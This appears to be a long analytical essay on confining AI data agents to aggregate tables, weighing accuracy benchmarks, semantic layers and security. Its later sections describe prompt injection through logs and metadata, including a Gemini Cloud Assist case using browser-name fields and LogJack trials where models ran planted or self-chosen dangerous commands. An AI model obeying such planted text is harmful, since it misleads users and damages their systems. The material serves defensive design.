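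An agent can pass the same mistake on to a whole company. Suppose the writing assistant's three paying customers spent these amounts in November:

| account | country | spend |
|---|---|---|
| u42 | Canada | $12 |
| u63 | Canada | $18 |
| u58 | Iceland | $60 |

The sales manager for Canada may see only Canadian rows. The agent has pass-through access, which means that it can read exactly what the person asking may read. The manager asks what customers spent on average in November, and the agent writes:

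```sql
SELECT AVG(spend) FROM november_spend;
```

A database that filters silently runs this instead:

```sql
SELECT AVG(spend) FROM november_spend
WHERE country = 'Canada';
```

The agent reports that customers spent $15 on average, but the true figure is $30. The number is plausible, and checking the agent's SQL would not help, because the query is correct and the filter that changed the answer isn't in it. If the finance director asks the same question and gets $30, the manager and the director may well blame the model. A manager who remembers the restriction could guess what happened, but the agent can't unless someone has told it about the filter.

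Under the non-Truman model, the database would reject the query. It accepts a query only if some query on the authorised views alone would always give the same answer. The manager's view contains all the Canadian rows, so "average spend in Canada" passes. "Average spend" fails because it also depends on the Icelandic customer's spending, which the view doesn't include.

The same test would let an agent write queries against a log that it can't read. Suppose the agent's only authorised view is `usage_by_day`, and it queries `requests` for the week's total requests. The system can calculate that total by adding up the daily counts in the view, so it runs the query and returns six. A query for the number of distinct users fails because the view contains nothing about users.

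Byun calls queries like these unconditionally valid when they pass regardless of the data. Others are valid only for the current data. For example, if a view shows the average grade for every course with more than ten students, a query for the average grade in course 101 is valid as long as that course has more than ten students.

Kanza and colleagues note that testing whether a query can be answered from the views may be undecidable, which means that no program could settle every case. A practical checker will therefore reject some queries that could have been answered from the views. Zhang and Mendelzon, in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, studied the version of the test that depends on the current data, in which the checker compares two queries only across databases that would produce the same views.

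An analytics agent can get most of the benefit without such a checker if it queries the views by name. Suppose the only spending table it can reach is a view called `canada_spend`. A query on `november_spend` then fails with an error, while a query on `canada_spend` shows the limit in the view's name. Ordinary grants on aggregate tables behave like this too, which is an advantage over silent filters. The disadvantage is the one that led people to filter queries in the first place. A company with forty sales regions needs either forty views or one view that filters by user, and the single view hides the limit again unless its description mentions it.

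### Refusing or answering a narrower question

After a rejection, the agent could decline to answer the manager, or it could query `canada_spend` and report the result, $15. If it leaves out the words "in Canada", it reproduces the Truman model's error in a database designed to avoid it.

A plain refusal would often be unhelpful, because the manager is responsible for Canada and quite possibly meant only Canada. But if the number is going into a report to the board, the Canadian average is worse than no answer. The agent usually can't tell which case applies, so the best reply is probably something like "I can see only Canada, where paying customers spent $15 on average in November." The limit belongs in the same sentence as the number, since people copy numbers without their footnotes.

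Anthropic's Slack agent relies on the model to report when a question is out of bounds. Software could make this more dependable by attaching the view's description to each result, so that the model reads "Canadian accounts only" next to the result of 15. The model could still leave the phrase out of its answer, but it would not have to remember a restriction from much earlier in the conversation.

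### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for confining an agent to aggregates has three premises:

1. The agent's task needs only summaries.
2. The agent can err, or someone can mislead it.
3. Access that the task doesn't need adds risk and brings no benefit.

If all three are true, the agent should be able to read the summaries and not the logs.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Uber acknowledged that Finch makes mistakes. Better models make them rarer, which weakens the argument somewhat, but a rare error can still be serious if the agent can read every customer's requests.

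The third premise is somewhat weaker than it looks. How much risk the extra access adds depends on what is in the log, and a log of factory oven temperatures needs little protection. "No benefit" is also too hasty, because an agent may need a table next month that it has no use for today. Someone then has to request access and someone else has to approve it. If that takes a week, employees may export the log and paste it into a chatbot, which is far worse than a careful grant would have been. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles addresses this sort of problem: protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely.

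Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Least privilege limits an agent to the data its task requires, whether aggregated or raw. A support agent that has to explain why a customer paid twice needs that customer's rows, so the principle allows access to them. An agent that answers marketing questions doesn't need payroll data, even in aggregate. The conclusion about logs therefore applies only to tasks that can be done with summaries.

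Exploratory work is a counterexample. In the week of 23 November, two of the writing assistant's six requests failed, and the manager wants to know why. `daily_usage` shows that both failures were in Canada, on different days, which does little to explain them. The cause could be the plan, the browser, the length of the request or something that no one has thought of. An engineer with the log would see that one failure came from a free account and the other from a paid one, and that the users had typed "Make it less formal" and "Summarise this contract". Perhaps in both cases a document hadn't uploaded. Nobody could have listed the necessary columns before the work began, so there was no "smallest set of permissions that the job requires" to grant.

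One reply is to give the reporting agent the aggregates and have a different agent, with wider access and closer supervision, investigate failures. This is how the airline treats its two kinds of clerk. The separation works less well in a conversation, where a manager can ask "how many requests failed?" and then "why?" in the next message.

Exploration often requires more dimensions rather than access to individual rows. To compare error rates by plan, browser and request length, for example, the agent only needs totals that it can group in new ways, and a restricted query over the log can supply them. Such queries are enough for much of most investigations, but not for the last step, in which someone reads the individual failed requests.

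For that step, the company can widen access once the need arises. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends that an agent give up any extra rights as soon as it completes the action that required them. If the agent can read metadata, such as the column names of `requests`, but none of the rows, it can say exactly which columns it wants and why. The approver still has to judge each request, and an agent that tests twenty hypotheses may make a separate request for each.

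Given these replies, the argument still supports starting with aggregates. Its first premise is usually true for recurring questions about usage or revenue but often false for diagnosis, so a company that never lets the agent go beyond aggregates gives up answers it could have had at an acceptable risk.

### Recent research on permissions for agents

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that current agents fall far short of least privilege. An agent typically has the same access to all its tools whatever the task. Often there is no developer to write a policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. The paper mentions that software could infer a policy from the user's request, or a company's administrators could write one that every agent must obey.

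Permissions are easier to set for an analytics agent than for the general-purpose assistants the paper addresses, because a data team already knows the tables and can write a policy as short as a grant on `usage_by_day`. Inferring permissions from each request is more attractive for an assistant with widely varying tasks, such as booking flights and editing files. It would sometimes work for data questions too. "How many requests failed on Monday?" plainly needs only counts, but "Why did they fail?" doesn't make clear which data the agent needs.

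*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* also calls least privilege a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it reads for an instruction and follows it. The paper adds that designers need to combine least privilege with defences that keep instructions and data apart. That seems right for analytics agents, because even an agent with very narrow permissions can follow a planted instruction to misreport the totals it is allowed to read.

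*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* proposes a more flexible arrangement than a fixed list of grants. One persistent agent holds the user's information, and separate agents handle particular tasks. A component between them decides what each task agent may receive, and withholds information when the privacy risk outweighs the usefulness. It can also ask a person for permission to release more. The paper argues that fixed rules tend to be too strict in some cases and too loose in others, which is the same difficulty that arises with exploratory work. But the component follows a learned policy, so it can misjudge a case, and although a grant is cruder, it is much easier to check.

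*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) is the most direct application to databases. It starts with a collection of plain-English questions and matching SQL, then adds policies that specify which tables and columns each user may access. The correct output is either a query or the words "Access Denied". One version trains a model to choose between them. In another, one model writes SQL without regard to permissions, and a second uses the query, the user's identity and the policy to determine whether the query may run.

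The checker rejects a query rather than silently filtering its results, so a user who gets an answer gets the answer to the query that the model wrote. Separating the writer from the checker also seems sensible, given how often the models that Fei and colleagues tested broke rules in their own prompts. Still, the checker is a language model doing a job that databases have done reliably since System R. The database already establishes which tables and columns a query reads before running it. A model's check is more useful as an early warning, backed by the database's own permissions. Unlike a permission system, a model could also suggest a question that the user is allowed to ask. With a fixed refusal phrase, the Canadian sales manager would read "Access Denied" and never learn that the Canadian average was available.

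## Does a narrower scope make answers more accurate?

There are good reasons to expect fewer wrong answers from an agent that can read only good tables, though it can still misuse them. Companies report very large gains after tidying up what their agents work from, but most of the measured gain seems to come from better tables and written explanations, which an agent can have without losing access to the raw logs.

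### Fewer chances to go wrong

With a narrow scope, the agent has fewer similar tables to choose from, and choosing the wrong one is the most common failure Anthropic sees. A narrow scope can also spare the agent from joining tables, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a shop has one table of orders and another of the items in each order. Order A cost $100 and contained three items. Order B cost $50 and contained one. A manager asks for the total value of orders that included stationery, and all four items happen to be stationery, so the answer is $150. The category is in the items table and the amount is in the orders table, so the agent joins them:

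```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE items.category = 'stationery';
```

The join produces one row per item and copies the order's full amount onto each row:

| order | item | amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | notebook | $100 |
| A | pen | $100 |
| A | stapler | $100 |
| B | notebook | $50 |

The query therefore returns $350. It runs without an error, and nobody would find the number odd unless they already knew roughly how much the shop sold. An agent that notices the repetition might add up only the distinct amounts, which gives $150 here but would miss an order if two orders cost the same. The reliable method is to find the orders that contain stationery first and then add each order's amount once.

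Joins can also lose rows. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2026) gives an example from a chemistry database, where the correct answer to a question about one atom is 498 connections. A query with two unnecessary joins returns 377, because an ordinary join drops every row whose linking value is missing.

The agent doesn't have to write a join if the data team has built a table with one row per order and a column that records whether the order included stationery. Uber built Finch on single-table marts for this reason.

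A prepared table can also apply filters in advance. The writing assistant's nightly program could leave out the company's test accounts, so no agent could forget to exclude them. This seems to matter a lot in practice. In the template for its skill, the folder of written guides its agent reads, Anthropic warns that hand-written filters for standard groups of users are the "dominant wrong-answer mode". Agreed metric definitions likewise fix formulas in advance. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a semantic layer as replacing the ill-posed task of translating arbitrary language into SQL with the better-posed task of matching a question to an agreed model of the business.

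Removing choices could make an agent much more accurate because each choice is another chance for error. Suppose the agent must choose a table, a join, a filter, a formula and a date range, and gets each one right 95% of the time. If a mistake in one choice doesn't change the likelihood of a mistake in another, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a prepared metric leaves only the choice of metric and the date range, the chance that both are right is 0.95², or about 90%.

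Real errors probably aren't independent. One wrong interpretation of "revenue" may lead the agent to pick both the wrong table and the wrong formula. If the errors always occurred together, the agent would be right 95% of the time with either five choices or two, so removing three would not improve accuracy. If they never occurred together, it would be right 75% of the time with five choices and 90% with two. Under these assumptions, the gain is therefore between zero and 15 percentage points, depending on how much the errors overlap. It would be smaller if the data team had removed the easy choices and left the hard ones, or if the agent caught some of its own mistakes.

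### Anthropic's results

Anthropic has reported the largest difference of any company. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude never got more than 21% of the company's internal test questions right without the skills. With them, Claude got more than 95% right overall and around 99% in some business areas.

The skills send the agent to the semantic layer first, but they also describe what one row of each important table means, warn about known pitfalls and require a second agent to look for faults in each query before the answer goes out. Anthropic measured this last step separately and found that it raised accuracy by 6%, used 32% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and made answers 72% slower. The company doesn't break down the rest of the gain.

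The guides also go out of date. Accuracy on the test questions fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% over a month because people kept changing the tables without updating the guides to match. Anthropic's account gives no sign that the agent's permissions changed during that month, so outdated guides alone can apparently lower accuracy by 30 points. Anthropic then moved the guides into the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check now flags changes to reporting tables that don't also update a guide.

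Anthropic let its agent search thousands of SQL files that staff had written for dashboards and past analyses, and confirmed from transcripts that the agent read them before each answer. Accuracy changed by less than a point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent had got wrong, but it was no more likely to start getting those questions right than the others. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was the lack of a structure connecting a question to the correct data, rather than access to past work.

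This result is evidence against the idea that giving an agent more to look at is enough to improve its answers. It also suggests that clutter isn't very harmful, since thousands of extra files didn't make the agent worse. The comparison is loose, though, because the files held old queries rather than tables of data. The agent also had its curated guides throughout, and a good guide may protect an agent from clutter about as well as restricting its access does.

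None of these tests changed which tables the agent could read. Anthropic's later Slack agent can't read raw events, and the data team reports about 95% accuracy for it, roughly the same as in June. This comparison shows no sign of a large benefit from limiting reach, but the two figures may be based on different questions, so a small benefit is still possible.

### Showing the model less

No one appears to have published a direct test of the principle. Such a test would give one model the same documentation and questions twice, once with credentials for the whole warehouse and once with credentials for only the curated tables, and count the right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Several researchers have run similar tests that vary how much of a database they show the model.

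In *Rethinking Schema Linking*, Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,534 questions about 11 databases. The models saw either the full schema (the list of tables and columns) or only the parts that an earlier step had selected as relevant to the question. Filtering raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 45.7% to 51.1% and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 52.1% to 57.9%, while two other models gained about three points each. The gain was roughly twice as large when the researchers provided exactly the tables and columns used in the correct query.

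These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The filter chose new tables for every question and still left out between 7% and 15% of the tables and columns that correct queries needed. A permission is much less precise because it stays the same for every question, so whoever sets it would have to anticipate everyone's questions at once.

Zhang and colleagues merged 11 databases into one with 75 tables to make the right tables harder to find. They then showed models only related groups of tables, added views with common joins already written, and gave tables and columns clearer names. Accuracy rose by up to 4.2%. They advise against a single view that joins everything, because the extra joins would distort results, as in the chemistry example.

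Stronger models also seem to do a little better when they see less of the schema. The agent in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* had to find the real names of tables and columns before it could write SQL. On 197 questions about databases in Google's BigQuery, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.6% right when the prompt listed the full schema, 78.2% when it could look up all the columns of a table it asked about, and 83.1% when a lookup returned only the items it named. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did worse when it saw less. On another set of questions, it got 26.9% right when it saw whole tables and 20.7% when it saw only what it asked for. A weak model may not know what to ask for. In both cases the agent chose what to look at and still had access to the rest.

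The best evidence for narrowing comes from a study that people cite against it. Zargari Marandi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 60 questions about drug safety data at Bayer. According to the summary in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, the model got 8.3% right from the schema alone and 78.3% right with a document explaining the business. Narrowing the schema without the document "only reduced failure rate to 50%", which the summary takes as proof that the document caused the improvement. But if the figures describe the same test, narrowing alone cut failures from about 92% to 50%, which is a very large improvement. GPT-4 was far weaker than current models and probably much easier to distract, so the effect is likely to be smaller today.

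*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* comes closest to separating the causes. It uses a set of questions about a payments company's data, most of them about which fees apply to which transactions. One version of the agent had plain SQL access. A second had a list of permitted tables, a set of lookup tools and an instruction to use them before writing SQL, but every description and formula that the tools should have returned was blank. A third had the same tools with the text restored. The share of hard questions that each version got right was:

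| model | plain SQL | tools and table list, no text | tools and table list, with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

Together, the list of tables, the tools and the instruction added 0 to 15 points, while the text added 26 to 36. The table list can't account for all of the smaller gain, because the agent with blank tools also followed a more careful procedure. The list had five tables and the benchmark seems to have few others, so there was little to exclude. A company with 70,000 datasets could see a bigger effect, but nobody has measured it.

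Where the text appeared also mattered. A fourth version of the agent had plain SQL access and the company's whole manual in its prompt. On Claude Sonnet 5, it answered 23.8% of hard questions correctly, hardly better than with no documentation. The agent with lookup tools could fetch the one rule it needed when it needed it. So narrowing what the model reads about the data clearly helps, and this doesn't require limiting the data itself.

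Routing can produce all of these gains. Blocking access to a table affects accuracy only when the agent would otherwise have used that table, and helps only if the agent's answers from it were usually wrong.

### Semantic layers against direct SQL

The best-known benchmark of semantic layers comes from dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, asked two models 11 questions about a fictional insurance company, 20 times each. In one condition the model wrote SQL directly, and in the other it queried the data through the semantic layer. The researchers then had a model build three new tables that joined some of the original ones, and repeated the whole test.

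| model and tables | direct SQL | semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100.0% |

dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* reports that, with the original tables, the semantic layer answered eight questions correctly every time but never the other three, which needed joins it couldn't express. Direct SQL answered those three correctly in 70% of Sonnet's attempts and all of Codex's. An agent confined to the semantic layer would have lost those correct answers, and with Codex it would have avoided no wrong ones on these questions. On the eight questions the layer did cover, however, it was much more reliable than direct SQL, which was right only 62.5% of the time with Sonnet and 51.2% with Codex.

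In the second half of the experiment, which matters more for the accuracy claim, direct SQL improved by 25.5 points with Sonnet and 19.6 with Codex after new tables were added alongside the old ones. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) describes the models as working against "a richer schema". Answers improved because some of the new tables suited the questions, even though the agent could see more tables than before. This is good evidence for building prepared tables, but it doesn't support removing detailed ones. However, the database was small enough to fit into the prompt, and extra tables might do more harm in a large warehouse.

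The benchmark has only 11 questions, and dbt Labs created the new tables to make all of them answerable. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that a rival product from Bodo was correct on all 220 attempts without a hand-built semantic layer. Bodo sells the product, but its result suggests that the benchmark is now too easy to be useful for ranking good systems.

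Cube, which also sells semantic layers, used more questions and a simpler comparison. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tested three models on 99 questions about a retailer's data, once with a short document of definitions and conventions and once without it. Each model had access to the same 25 tables in both conditions. Accuracy was between 45.5% and 50.5% without the document and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it, so the models gained 17 to 23 points with no change in access. They wrote one query per question and couldn't see errors or try again, so a modern agent would probably score higher in both conditions.

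Software that writes the SQL can make an agent less accurate. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* also tested its agent without that software. This version could only look up the real column behind each business term, and had to write all the SQL itself. It scored higher in all eight combinations of model and database, and the difference was statistically significant in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on BigQuery, it got 83.1% right, compared with 64.8% for the version with the semantic layer.

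The main reason is that the layer couldn't handle some of the agent's requests. It could follow only one link between tables at a time, and 67 of its 436 BigQuery metrics failed to run. In one example, the agent asked for data that needed three tables, and the software silently dropped a filter because it had no link defined between two of them. The agent often spent several turns on requests like this and then wrote the query itself. The dbt Labs results came from questions that the layer could express, which explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

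*Symbolic Separation* (Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini, 2026) tests an agent that answers questions about a supercomputer's sensor readings and jobs. The agent can reach the data only through a knowledge graph, a map of how machines, sensors and jobs relate to each other, and software rejects any query that doesn't fit the map. It completed 86% of its tasks, compared with 43% for a similar agent without the graph. But the graph also gave the agent information about how the data fitted together, which the other agent had to work out for itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the restriction would have helped an agent that already had the same map.

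Precomputed answers have the same strengths and limits as the layer in the dbt Labs test. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* tested two database views built from the written fee definitions. The views gave the right answer to all 176 hard questions they covered, or 53% of the hard set, and to none of the rest. On those 176 questions, agents that read the definitions and wrote their own SQL were right between 60.8% of the time, for the weakest model, and 94.9%, for GPT-5.6. The views would therefore have raised the weakest model's accuracy on these questions by 39 points, but GPT-5.6's by only five. GPT-5.6 also correctly answered more than half of the harder fee questions, which the views didn't cover. Its accuracy across the whole hard set was 77.4%, compared with 53% for the views alone.

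A stored answer is probably more accurate than a model's own query when somebody anticipated the question, though the gap shrinks as models improve. Stored answers don't cover questions that nobody anticipated, so a company likely does best if its agent can also write its own queries.

### General agents and the "bitter lesson"

If better models need less help with joins, some of the tooling built around them may become unnecessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computing power eventually tend to beat systems with human knowledge built in. Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to data agents in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*

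Researchers from Berkeley and Stanford compared specialised data agents with OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, on two sets of questions, running each agent with three models released between early 2025 and mid-2026. The specialised agent was ahead on one set with the oldest model, o3, but Codex was clearly ahead on both with the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder set, Codex scored over 35 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol than with o3 and needed about a quarter as many steps. The size of the gap is less certain than the trend, because one of the specialised agents was a partial reconstruction of a system whose full code isn't public.

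More than 60% of the general agent's remaining mistakes came from misreading the question, using the wrong table or metric, or matching up the wrong identifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the mistakes itself, so the breakdown depends on its judgement, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experience. Training can teach a model to write correct SQL, but not that the finance department excludes refunds from revenue or that staff stopped updating a table in March.

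Patel and colleagues then had the model write notes for itself, using 12 example questions, and tested the notes on 42 others. The best notes, which were 2.5 kilobytes long and cost $1.09 to produce, raised accuracy by 19 points, or about eight questions. A much longer set, which described the databases in detail, cost $9.60 and slightly lowered accuracy, though it saved the agent some exploring. The agent could reach the same databases in every condition.

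The successful notes include advice that fits the stationery query, such as working out what each row represents, removing duplicates when an order or person can appear more than once, and checking whether a join multiplies rows. A data team can prevent the $350 answer by providing a table that needs no join, but a paragraph of instructions may now also prevent it most of the time.

This weakens the accuracy claim for prepared joins, which help less as models get better at joins. An agreed definition of revenue is as useful as ever, because no amount of skill at SQL will reveal which definition a company has chosen. We can't learn much about permissions from the study, since a general coding agent with access to one curated table is still a general coding agent.

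Researchers also don't fully agree on what a convenient table looks like. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, asked models the same questions about the same data in different table layouts, and the models' queries often returned very different answers. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4o, found that merging tables helped and that extra linking tables made queries more complicated. A company should probably test its layout with its own questions before assuming that a wide, pre-joined table will help.

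### When the shared definition is wrong

The main objection to the accuracy claim is that a single source of truth can be wrong. Suppose the writing assistant's nightly program fails to exclude test accounts. Every agent and dashboard that reads `daily_usage` will then overstate the number of users. Staff who ask the agent the same question on different days, or check its answer against the dashboard, will find that the numbers agree and reasonably take this as a good sign. If analysts had each worked from the log, only some would have remembered to exclude the test accounts, and the disagreement between their counts would have exposed the problem. Uber's two conflicting session counts were a nuisance, but they showed that at least one count was wrong.

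*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* shows how many answers a single definition can affect. In the payments company's manual, a blank field in a fee rule means the rule applies to everything. Some fields in the data contain an empty list instead, which the manual doesn't mention. The researcher decided that an empty list means the same thing as a blank, which seems right and reproduces the benchmark's answers. The opposite reading would have changed the answers to 87 of the 97 questions it was relevant to. A data team that made that mistake in an aggregate table would give everyone who asked about fees consistent but wrong answers.

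Such errors can be very hard to spot in the result. One question in the same study asks for the average fee on a €50 credit transaction, and the correct answer is 0.352294. The agent with plain SQL access answered 0.353053 because it ignored the fee rules with blank fields. The agent with the manual in its prompt made the same mistake and gave the same figure. That figure is only about 0.2% too high, so a reader would be unlikely to question it, and checking one agent's answer against the other's would have seemed to confirm it.

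Anthropic says that none of its methods fully catches wrong answers that look plausible and that people use without objection. At 95% accuracy, about 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the reader usually can't tell which. Anthropic also tried having a model write the definitions from raw tables and past queries. The results looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities the team was trying to remove, and accuracy was worse than with a smaller set of definitions curated by humans.

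Anthropic's first defence is a label on every answer that states the data's source, how fresh it is and which team owns it. A reader who sees "raw table, freshness unknown" knows to check the number before passing it on. But the label doesn't show whether the number is right. If the semantic layer's definition is wrong, the resulting number still gets the highest grade of trust. The model also writes the label itself and could get it wrong.

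Tests are a stronger defence, as long as they don't contain the same error. Anthropic keeps a set of questions with known answers for each business area, and at first it didn't release the agent to an area's users until the agent got about 90% of them right. It also compares the agent's answers on the most important metrics with the official dashboard every day. This would catch an agent that had started using the wrong table, but not the forgotten test accounts, because the dashboard would include them too. To find those, someone has to independently recalculate the number from the log or from an outside record such as the bank's list of payments. An agent limited to aggregates can't do this, so a company that uses one needs a person or a separate program with wider access to check the tables the agent relies on.

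The last check is human approval, which Anthropic requires for anything that goes to its leaders. A reviewer who knows the business may notice that a number is too high even when the SQL is correct, but one who only checks that the agent used the official definition will approve the error. Because approval takes time, Anthropic doesn't require it for everything, and an unreviewed routine answer can still lead a team to drop a product that was doing well.

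Shared definitions are easier to correct when they're wrong, because a company can fix them in one place. If forty analysts have each copied a faulty formula into their own queries, somebody has to find all forty. With an aggregate table, the data team fixes the nightly program and rebuilds the past days, and later answers use the corrected formula. The team still has to tell the people who used the old numbers, which it can do only if it has kept a record of who asked.

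## What a narrow scope contains when the agent errs or is manipulated

A company can't catch every wrong answer, and an agent can also fail in ways unrelated to accuracy. It might reveal a customer's data, follow instructions planted by an outsider, run up a huge bill or delete a table. Confining the agent to aggregates protects strongly against some of these harms but does nothing to prevent others.

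| harm | what confining the agent to aggregates does | what else limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| disclosure of personal or secret data | removes most of it, unless groups are very small | blocking sensitive columns and rows |
| obedience to hostile text | removes most of the text, and leaves an obedient agent less to reveal | fewer tools, human approval of actions |
| runaway query cost | makes the worst single query much cheaper | limits on time, steps and spending |
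| altered or deleted data | nothing | read-only credentials, separate backups |
| decisions based on a wrong number | nothing | independent checks |

### What raw logs contain

Developers keep logs to find out later what went wrong, and they tend to record more than any report needs. *SDLog* (2025), a study of sensitive information in software logs, lists IP addresses, usernames, file paths and web addresses among the details that commonly appear. Some of these details identify a person only in combination. The code u58 in `requests` does not identify anyone by itself, but a colleague who knows the company's few Icelandic customers might recognise the one who asked about a blood test that evening.

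Passwords and keys get into logs by accident. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) treats this as a recognised class of security flaw and gives the example of Apache Zeppelin, a data analysis tool whose most detailed logs included an encrypted user key. Asan (2026), in *What the Model Never Sees*, describes access tokens in request logs and database logins in crash reports. Leaking these is worse than leaking most personal details because they give access to other systems. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €91 million after the company inadvertently stored some users' passwords unencrypted on its internal systems. The writing assistant would collect secrets even if its engineers made no mistakes, because some user will eventually paste a password into a request.

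Instead of withholding the log, an operator can remove the secrets before the model reads it. Asan's employer, Edge Delta, replaces each secret it detects with a placeholder containing a short code computed from the secret, so an agent can still tell that two services use the same key. The software leaves in names, email addresses and IP addresses because engineers need them to investigate faults. If the redaction step fails completely, the software sends the prompt to the model unredacted, because Edge Delta would rather lose the protection than lose the agent during an outage.

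That may well be the right choice for an agent that investigates outages. `daily_usage` is safer for an agent that counts users, because it has no request text to redact. If the nightly program fails, the agent gets old counts rather than unfiltered text.

### Text written by outsiders

Logs also expose an agent to prompt injection, because outsiders can write to them without an account. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that outsiders choose much of what a web server records, including the address they request, the name their browser gives and the username they try to log in with.

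Researchers at the security company Tenable manipulated Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google product that explains log entries, through the logs it read. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that an attacker could place instructions in a company's log by sending a request to its public service. When an employee asked the assistant to explain the entry, it followed the instructions and displayed a link to a phishing page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* adds that the researchers put the text in the browser-name field. Google has since fixed the flaw.

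Models vary widely in how often they obey commands planted in the data they read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) had eight models debug cloud systems using logs that contained planted commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, although it ran other dangerous commands of its own in 19%. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and fix nothing, most stopped obeying the planted commands entirely, but Llama still obeyed them in 30% of trials. Without that instruction, Llama ran dangerous commands 44% of the time even when the logs were harmless, so a log can mislead an agent without any attacker.

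Filters did little to help. Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 texts Shah planted in logs and Google's flagged none, though both detected the same texts outside a log.

Current models probably resist prompt injection better than earlier ones. But David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the problem may never go away completely. A language model processes commands and data as one stream of text, whereas a database can keep them apart. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes controlling what enters that stream, with the rule that "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt".

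Numeric aggregates come close to enforcing this rule. A count of requests is a number no matter what visitors type, so an outsider can inflate it by sending more requests but can't insert text into it.

Free-text dimensions undo this protection. If the writing assistant's data team builds a table of daily requests by browser name, each different name becomes a row label, copied exactly as the visitor's software sent it, so a planted instruction ends up in the aggregate table. Requiring at least ten requests per row doesn't help much, because the outsider can send the same text ten times. The table is safer if the nightly program converts the names to a fixed list, such as "Chrome", "Safari" and "other". The `country` column in `daily_usage` is safe for the same reason if the company assigns countries from a list, but not if users type them in.

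Questions about free text, such as what people in Iceland wanted help with, also seem to be the riskiest kind because they ask for summaries. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found that planted text distorted a model's summaries of logs much more easily than its classifications, although it tested only GPT-4o mini, an old model.

Metadata can carry hostile text too. dbt-tools is software that shows agents the records of a data project. Its *Agent safety* documentation tells users to distrust table and column descriptions and error messages, because anyone who contributed to the project may have written them. Far fewer people can edit a description than can visit a website, so the risk is smaller. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on six analytics agents. False facts planted in places such as column comments often had no effect, because the agents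 didn't read them. An agent that reads the descriptions before every query, as the better ones now do, would presumably be easier to mislead this way.

### The confused deputy

In the 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory to save usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

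The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which it was using. He proposes using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user would not have one.

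An analytics bot in a shared Slack channel has the same problem if it uses a single service account. Suppose the writing assistant's bot can read the `accounts` table, and somebody adds an outside contractor to the channel. The contractor has no database login but can ask the bot which customers in Iceland pay. The contractor doesn't need to trick the bot, because everyone who can ask it questions has its access. Before adding a bot to a channel, a company should consider whether it would give every member the bot's login.

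A shared account also makes misuse harder to investigate. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney note in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the system receiving a request may show which credential was used but not whether a person or an agent made the request.

Pass-through access is closer to Hardy's remedy, because each query runs with the authority of the person asking. It would stop the contractor, but an agent that followed planted text would still have the authority of whoever was using it, and a finance director's authority is wide. A company can guard against both by allowing a query only if the person and the agent each have permission to run it.

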